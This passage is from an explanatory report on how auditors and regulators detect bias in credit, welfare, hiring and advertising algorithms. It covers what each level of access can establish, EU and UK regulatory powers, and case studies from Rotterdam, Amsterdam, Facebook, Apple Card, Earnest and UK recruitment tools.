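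Suppose a bank records 20 yes/no features, each of which splits its applicants evenly and independently of the others. An explanation that applies only to people who match the applicant on all 20 covers about one person in a million, so a bank with 100,000 applicants would probably have no other applicant to test it on. An explanation that applies to everyone who matches on three features would cover one person in eight.

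Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also prove that auditing becomes possible when explanations cover reasonably large neighbourhoods. A regulator could therefore ask companies to state how many people each explanation applies to, and give little weight to those that cover almost nobody. An explanation that covers enough people may still mislead, and Günther and colleagues later showed that it may also reveal little about how the model treats other people.

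The difficulty largely disappears if the auditor can run invented applicants through the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations then become redundant, because the auditor can test the decisions directly. That is right if the question is whether the model treats a group worse. But an auditor with limited time still has to decide what to test, and an explanation that includes the address suggests a place to start, though its absence from an explanation doesn't justify skipping the test.

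### What each level of access can establish

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. They recommended access to the model's weights and internal activity, and to documents, code and data from its development. Auditors can use these kinds of access to answer different questions about bias.

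An examiner can learn from documents what the company says it did. The toy bank's file would show that the model learned from loan officers' decisions and that it uses the district. Both facts are warning signs, but neither shows how large the gap in approvals is. Documents can also show that the company never compared groups, which might itself breach a duty to test.

Queries show how the model responds to chosen inputs. Eight would be enough to reconstruct every decision the toy model can make. For a larger model, the examiner has to take a sample. Suppose an examiner swaps one attribute in 1,000 randomly selected applications and no decision changes. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the examiner can be 95% confident that the swap would change fewer than about 0.3% of decisions on applications from the same population. This result doesn't cover other attributes,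 and it is of little use unless the company has connected the examiner to the version its customers face, with the same instructions and cut-off.

Examiners can also run their own dataset through the model, as Bordt and colleagues recommend, and compare approval rates or errors between groups. Because the examiner designs the test, the bank cannot skew the result in its favour. However, the people in that dataset may differ from the bank's applicants.

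Records of actual decisions, with each applicant's group, avoid that problem. They would show that the toy bank approved 45% of group P and 30% of group Q. If the records include repayments, the examiner can also check whether borrowers in the two groups defaulted equally often, but not whether the applicants the bank refused would have repaid. For a credit model, these records are usually the most useful evidence of indirect discrimination, because the legal question starts from how real applicants fared.

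Training data can show where a gap came from. The toy bank's archive would show that officers lent to northerners with a good income and some arrears but not to otherwise identical southerners. The examiner could also train a model without the district variable to see whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. At the same cut-off, the new model would agree with the archive on 87.5% of decisions. This figure measures agreement with the loan officers, so the examiner would need repayment data to tell whether the new model makes worse lending decisions.

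Access to weights matters most for language models. An examiner who has the weights can trace internal activity, edit it as Karvonen and Marks did, or train the model further to see whether hidden behaviour emerges. But weights do not include information about an employer's prompt or the mix of applicants. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards to limit leaks, so a company's concern about its secrets is not a sufficient reason to refuse all access.

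### When nobody has recorded ethnicity

Auditors often have a system's decisions but not the protected characteristics of the people it made them about. US rules generally bar lenders from asking about race in consumer lending other than mortgages, and many European companies have avoided collecting such data. American regulators and researchers have therefore estimated ethnicity from surnames and addresses. Even equally accurate estimates can overstate or understate the disparity between groups.

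Suppose one auditor of the toy bank guesses each applicant's group from their surname. The guesses are right 80% of the time, and the errors are unrelated to the bank's decisions. A second auditor assigns every northerner to group P and every southerner to group Q, and is also right 80% of the time.

| How the auditor identifies groups | Approval rate, P | Approval rate, Q | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
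| True membership | 45% | 30% | 15 points |
| Surname | 42% | 33% | 9 points |
| District | 50% | 25% | 25 points |

The surname method understates the gap because it mixes the two groups, while the district method overstates it because the bank also uses the district. An auditor who knew the surname method's error rate could correct its estimate by dividing 9 points by 0.6, which gives the true gap of 15 points. The same correction would push the district estimate further above the true gap.

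A confidential survey of applicants would avoid the guessing. With 500 respondents from each group, the auditor could estimate the toy bank's gap to within about six percentage points. This assumes that people who answer resemble those who don't, which may be untrue if refused applicants are angrier or more distrustful.

### Who has the power to test

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, appoint independent experts, and evaluate a model through an interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

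The Commission may evaluate a model only to check whether its provider meets the Act's duties for general-purpose models, or to investigate systemic risks, which can include large-scale harm to fundamental rights. One employer's biased ranking of candidates would not normally count as a systemic risk. National authorities are mainly responsible for such cases. The Act gives them full access to the data used to train and test high-risk systems, and to source code if other checks prove insufficient, but the main duties they would enforce do not apply until December 2027.

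British regulators have less power before a system is in use. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both Houses of Parliament, found the law "patchy and confused". It criticised large developers' freedom to pass liability to deploying organisations, which often have fewer resources and are not best placed to identify risks. One of its examples is prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people.

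According to the committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), regulators cannot test systems before release or block those that pose unacceptable risks. Developers cooperate with the government's AI Security Institute voluntarily, and the institute has no statutory powers. The committee wants a single regulator, prior approval for high-risk systems and due diligence duties throughout the supply chain. It also warns that having a "human in the loop" is not by itself meaningful human involvement.

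Regulators would need staff and money as well as legal powers. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that the UK has at least 13 regulators whose remits involve AI, and that they told the committee in February that a lack of resources was their greatest problem.

The committee also wants organisations to explain the use of AI in decisions with significant effects. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) quotes its call for a "full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for". This would help people who don't know that a model was used to assess them, but an explanation of a system's purpose would not reveal a proxy. Powers to test systems could do more to reveal proxies if regulators also use them after release, because the hiring experiments found gaps that appeared only when the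 prompt contained an employer's details. The government's response was due on 14 November. It had not appeared by 1 December, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

### Banks that cannot fully explain their models

Banking supervisors face a further difficulty, because the bank itself may not understand the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations of explanation methods:

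- An explanation may not match the model's actual decision.
- A small change in the input can produce a drastically different explanation.
- An explanation may not hold for a wider population.
- No accepted measure shows whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

In their guidance on models, supervisors tell banks to apply stricter checks to riskier models, and complexity counts towards the risk rating. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues remark that, "somewhat ironically", explainability therefore matters most for the models that lack it. It makes sense to apply the strictest checks to the models that are hardest to understand, but a bank may be unable to pass them however hard it tries.

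In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from third parties. Suppliers may refuse to reveal how a model works, and few banks can afford to build their own large language model. Supervisors treat third-party models differently. US guidance lets banks rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the model with others. Japanese guidance allows validation based on the best available information, while the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a third-party model unfit for use if the bank does not fully understand it.

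Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest accepting some models that fall short of the usual standard of explainability, provided the shortfall is limited and each model performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. They want developers to justify complexity by comparing their model with simpler challengers in varied scenarios. Safeguards could include frequent testing for consistent outputs (sometimes by outsiders), continuous monitoring, human oversight and mechanisms that automatically stop the model in extreme situations. If flaws could seriously harm consumers or the bank, the bank should be ready to stop using the model quickly.

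They are more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or set a stricter minimum requirement that applies even when the model's result is lower.

The proposal is sensible for preventing financial losses, but it could miss bias. Testing for consistency would not expose the toy bank, which gives the same biased answer every time. Comparing performance could even favour a biased model if a bank measures it against past human decisions, as the admissions experiment showed. A supervisor who granted such an exception for credit scoring would also need to require the bank to compare outcomes between groups.

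### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects this compromise for high-stakes decisions. In a 2019 article, she argued that people should use inherently interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. A separate explanation cannot match the model perfectly, because if it did, the model would be unnecessary. If it matches 90% of the model's decisions, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the person reading it doesn't know which group their case is in.

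Rudin also disputes that interpretability generally makes a model less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as income or previous convictions, she finds that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. Her best-known example is a list of three rules that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts. One of the rules applies to men aged 18 to 20, so anyone who reads the list can see that it uses sex as a factor. An examiner would have to test a black box to find that out.

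The usual reply to Rudin is that complex models sometimes perform better, and that banning them would deny lenders and customers the benefits. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues take this view, though they acknowledge the doubts expressed in a report involving Canada's banking supervisor about whether complexity always brings greater accuracy. For a credit model with a few dozen features, the lender can settle the question by building a complex model and an interpretable one and comparing them. Rudin's argument is weaker for CVs and letters, because no interpretable model yet reads them as well as a large language model.

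Interpretable models do not remove the conflict of interest either. Bordt and colleagues expected them to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting. A company with several equally accurate formulas could still choose one whose features look respectable. People may also fail to object to a rule they can see. In the FCA's experiment, people who saw the lender's exact rule challenged fewer wrongful refusals than those who saw only the data.

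Rudin's approach would still save an examiner a good deal of work. At the toy bank, the examiner could read from the formula that a North address is worth 20 points, without any dispute over a reference group. The examiner could then go straight to finding out who lives there and whether the address helps to predict repayment.

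## How investigators found bias in real systems

Investigators have examined several systems that governments and companies used on real people. Their access ranged from a complete model file in Rotterdam to an ordinary advertiser's account on Facebook, so the kinds of evidence they could collect varied.

### Rotterdam's fraud scores

Between 2017 and 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model calculated a risk score from 315 features, including age, sex, language skills, neighbourhood and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. On average, the city investigated about 1,000 people with the highest scores each year. Some only had to provide documents, but inspectors visited others at home and reportedly went through their laundry. People could lose their benefits over small errors.

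The scores came from 500 decision trees, each correcting the mistakes of the ones before it, so nobody could have understood the model just by reading it. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* how they and other journalists spent nearly two years obtaining the model. The city gave them the code, the list of features and eventually the model. The city refused to release the training data, but accidentally left real records, without names, in a file of charts. The journalists never received the labels, which recorded whether investigators had found fraud.

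With the model and the records, the journalists could run two tests. First, they compared the scores of real groups, such as men and women. Second, they ran a paired test on thousands of people at once by making two copies of the data, changing everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and running both through the model. They treated the top 10% of scores in the original data as high-risk.

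The results for parents show why the journalists needed both tests. Among the real records, parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of 1.7. When the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the factor fell to 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from other features that parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship.

For women, the pattern was the opposite. Their average score was only 0.01 higher than men's in the real data because other features offset part of the penalty. Changing only the sex produced a difference of almost 0.02, and in this paired test the model put women in the high-risk group 1.25 times as often as men.

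Language made a larger difference. About 20 features recorded people's languages and how well they spoke Dutch. The model flagged people 2.2 times as often when the journalists set everyone's Dutch to poor as when they set it to good. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had already found that selecting people for checks by language was indirect discrimination on the basis of origin. Combining several characteristics widened the gap further, and the model flagged a typical migrant mother more than five times as often as a single Dutch man.

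The city's global explanation, a ranking of features by importance, was useful but limited. Age came first, with nearly three times the effect of the next feature, and younger people got higher scores. The ranking couldn't show whether that was reasonable, but the training data gave strong reason to doubt it, because they included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample of that size would have had about 880.

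The journalists could tell that the model flagged women more often than men, but without the labels they could not tell whether it also wrongly flagged women more often. In the city's own accuracy tests, the model was 50% better than picking people at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results for the journalists, called this "essentially random guessing".

Rotterdam had paused the model in 2021, before the journalists published their findings in 2023. According to an account published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, government-backed auditors had found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them, and that some of its data could lead to biased results. The city told the journalists that its own assessments had also found bias and that it had changed the selection of features four times before giving up. But it confirmed that it had never used a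 script in its code that compared groups. It accepted the journalists' overall findings and agreed that the language features were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background.

### An interpretable model in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, was supposed to choose which welfare applications to investigate, with fewer investigations and less bias than when caseworkers chose. It was an explainable boosting machine, an inherently interpretable type of generalised additive model, and used only 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

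Amsterdam described its welfare fraud model as transparent and explainable in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city immediately granted the newsroom's request for documents and code in January 2023. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back totals for each group. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

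The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Staff then rechecked applications the model had flagged, without consequences for the applicants, to see how often the model was wrong. The table shows results for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
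| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but against Dutch applicants by the last, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The measures conflict because staff thought investigations were justified at different rates for the two groups, which the figures imply were about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. When these rates differ, a model generally can't equalise all four measures. The city admitted that the staff judgements behind the rates were subjective.

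Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before replacing people with a model. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

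To correct the model, the city changed how much each training example counted. Among people whose applications had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. It did the reverse for everyone else. The gap in the city's chosen measure almost disappeared, but the gap in the last row of the table grew. The difference between parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, also grew.

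In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations than before, and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

Some of this reversal could have been due to chance. If the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men and the model wrongly flagged about 15% of them, a 22% difference between the sexes would occur about one time in ten even with no bias. Chance would be a less likely explanation if the error rate were higher, and the model did flag too many people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city set the cut-off too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only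 about 7% of people. It was harder to explain why the errors shifted from one group to another.

Interpretability still had benefits, since outsiders could inspect the features and test a hypothetical applicant. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates objected to some of the proposed features, and the city removed several, including age. But each time, the evidence of bias came from counting errors by group. Seeing how the model added up its 15 features did not enable the city to predict that the bias would reverse, or to explain the reversal afterwards.

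The council had wanted the whole experiment stopped, and the responsible city official ended it in November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers, even though it had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. After the Pulitzer Center's partners published the story, the city confirmed that it had not looked at whether applicants had children. The city's register entry now lists the model as out of use but still describes it as treating most groups more equally than caseworkers do.

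### Job adverts on Facebook

The campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook's model through the service Facebook sells to any advertiser, without access to the model itself, its data or its developers. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann, described the method in an interview with the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. The researchers took real vacancies from the job site Indeed, gave them gender-neutral pictures and wording, and paid Facebook to show them. After about a week, they checked who had seen each one. The figures came from Ad Manager, Facebook's tool for advertisers, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*.

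In the UK, Global Witness found that 96% of the people who saw its Facebook advert for mechanics were men, while 95% of those who saw its advert for nursery nurses were women. The split was less extreme for pilots (75% men) and psychologists (77% women). The researchers had not asked Facebook to favour either sex. Facebook's system chose the audience to get the best response.

An uneven mix of men and women on Facebook could not explain these results, because a surplus of men would have pushed every advert towards men. Other advertisers' bids for particular users may have contributed, and an outside test cannot separate their effect from that of Facebook's predictions. Such a test can still show that Facebook's system as a whole delivered the adverts along stereotyped lines.

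Similar tests in the Netherlands led to a complaint to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In those tests, Facebook showed adverts for receptionists to women 97% of the time and adverts for mechanics to men 96% of the time, according to *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, a statement from the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that across the countries covered in 2022 and 2023, including France, men made up 90.9% of viewers of adverts for stereotypically male jobs, and women made up 78.6% for stereotypically female ones.

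On 18 February 2025, the institute found that Meta Ireland, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated against users by sex. Tests done without inside access were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to disprove. According to MediaLaws, Meta acknowledged that its algorithm could use data on gender and did not refute the claim that this could reinforce stereotypes. The system learns from what users click on, so it can pick up their existing habits and limit which jobs they see next.

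Meta argued that it did not let advertisers target job adverts by gender. This did not answer the complaint, because the researchers had not targeted anyone. Meta also disputed the Dutch institute's jurisdiction. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the institute held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it. Bannor said that the researchers had also found differences by age, but that the institute did not find age discrimination.

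The institute's opinions are not legally binding. France's equalities regulator, the Défenseur des Droits, reached the same conclusion about sex discrimination on 10 October 2025, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The regulator recommended changes and gave Meta three months to report on them. A fuller version of the report on LexisNexis quotes Meta's reply: "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options."

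Explanation played no part in finding the bias. It might have helped Meta's defence by showing that something other than gender stereotypes caused the pattern. Putting this burden of proof on companies gives them a reason to investigate their own systems, and it works even when the complainant doesn't know how the model reaches its results.

### Apple Card and the missing reasons

Complaints about Apple Card began in November 2019, when the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that he had received 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Customer service staff could not tell him why and referred to the algorithm. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, replied that it did not know applicants' sex when it made its decisions. This was a weak defence, since other data about applicants could still have acted as a proxy for sex.

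The New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers in the state, could demand much better evidence than the couple's credit limits. It obtained the bank's policies, interviewed people who had complained, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It used regression to estimate how outcomes differed between men and women after allowing for differences in things like income and credit history. Lenders generally may not ask credit card applicants their sex, so such a comparison has to rely on estimating it, for example from first names.

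In its March 2021 report, the department said it had found no unlawful discrimination against women, either deliberate or through disparate impact. The bank also gave reasons for the decisions that people had complained about, such as credit scores, debts and missed payments. Lenders assess each person separately, although many couples had assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same limit. Someone who mostly uses a spouse's card may have a thinner credit record.

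These reasons answered individual complaints, but only the data on all applicants could show how the bank treated women in general. If the bank had given clear reasons at the start, it might have avoided some complaints. The department criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency, and both companies took steps to improve in these areas.

As with the toy bank, the finding depends on which grounds for lending count as legitimate. The regression would not count a disadvantage women faced because past discrimination had lowered their incomes or shortened their credit records. The department's head, Linda Lacewell, made a related point when she said the inquiry was a reminder of continuing disparities in access to credit.

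### Student loans and recruitment tools

In July 2025, Earnest, a company that refinances student loans, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the Massachusetts Attorney General's allegations about its lending models. The Attorney General can demand a company's internal records, and several of the allegations concerned features and rules that anyone could have seen in those records.

One feature Earnest used was the cohort default rate, the share of a college's former students who default on their loans. According to the Attorney General, using it made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or offered worse terms. An applicant with an excellent payment record could lose points because other students from the same college had defaulted. A separate rule automatically rejected applicants who did not have at least a green card, the US permit for permanent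 residence. The Attorney General also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary decisions by its staff, much as the toy bank's model was trained on its loan officers' decisions.

The Attorney General also alleged that some of Earnest's refusal letters did not give applicants accurate reasons, so applicants could not rely on the letters to learn that their college had been a factor in the decision. Earnest agreed to test its models, keep written records of how it uses them and report to the Attorney General. Under Massachusetts law, a settlement of this kind is not an admission, and no court ruled on the allegations.

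The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, carried out voluntary audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools. In November 2024, the office reported that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and that others guessed people's gender and ethnicity from their applications or just their names. Some suppliers used these guesses to check for bias, but the office considered them too inaccurate for that purpose.

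The office made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them in full or in part. Its auditors mainly examined how the tools worked and how the companies handled data. They did not publish a comparison of how candidates from different groups fared, so the audits exposed risks of discrimination but did not measure how much discrimination occurred.

### Employees' accusations in 2026

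Twenty-six employees sued Meta in a federal court in California in July 2026 over its decision to cut about 8,000 jobs, nearly 10% of its workforce. La Télé's *Meta accusé d’utiliser l’IA pour sélectionner les employés à licencier* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses Meta of using internal AI systems to rank people by performance and productivity. The employees say these rankings penalised anyone who had taken parental or medical leave or asked for disability adjustments. Meta replied that people made the decisions, not AI.

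If the employees are right, the problem resembles the health-cost algorithm's, because recorded output is a poor measure of how well someone works if they were on leave for part of the year. Even if Meta's reply is true, it would not rule out bias, since the people who make the final choice may still follow a biased ranking. The court would need to see the rankings and compare employees who took leave with similar employees who did not.

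Former employees of a start-up in Alsace say it used AI to help build recruitment software that excluded women, older people and people of African origin, according to Boursorama's *Ni femmes, ni profils "exotiques"* (2026). The company disputes this. Any instructions to exclude these groups would be in the software or its development records, and investigators could recognise them without an explanation method.

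### Where the evidence came from

The table compares the six cases that produced findings, recommendations or a settlement.

| Case | Investigators' access | Main evidence | Part played by explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | Model, code and training data without labels | Tests on real and altered records | A ranking of features pointed to age |
| Amsterdam | Model, code and totals by group | Errors counted by group | People could check the features, but not foresee the reversal |
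| Facebook | An advertiser's account | Tests from outside | None in finding the bias |
| Apple Card | Documents, interviews and lending data | Lending outcomes compared by sex | Reasons answered individual complaints |
| Earnest | Company records | Features, rules and their alleged effects | Allegedly inaccurate reasons were part of the case |
| UK recruitment tools | Voluntary audits | Functions of the tools and companies' practices | Little in the published findings |

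Outcome statistics were the decisive evidence in two of the six cases, Amsterdam and Apple Card, though for Apple Card they indicated no unlawful bias. Tests from outside were decisive in the Facebook case. The Rotterdam journalists also ran tests, but they needed the model file to do so. In the cases of Earnest and the recruitment tools, much of the evidence came from examining what the systems used and what they allowed people to do. None of the six cases relied mainly on evidence from a post hoc method such as SHAP, LIME or a counterfactual explanation.

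Six well-known cases are too few to show how often each approach works, and companies may have used explanation methods to find and fix biases that never became public. But the cases differ in a way that fits the earlier experiments. Investigators could find Earnest's immigration rule and the recruiters' filters by reading how the systems worked, because the bias was written into a rule. Amsterdam had removed every obviously suspect feature from its model, so investigators there had to count whom the model wrongly flagged.
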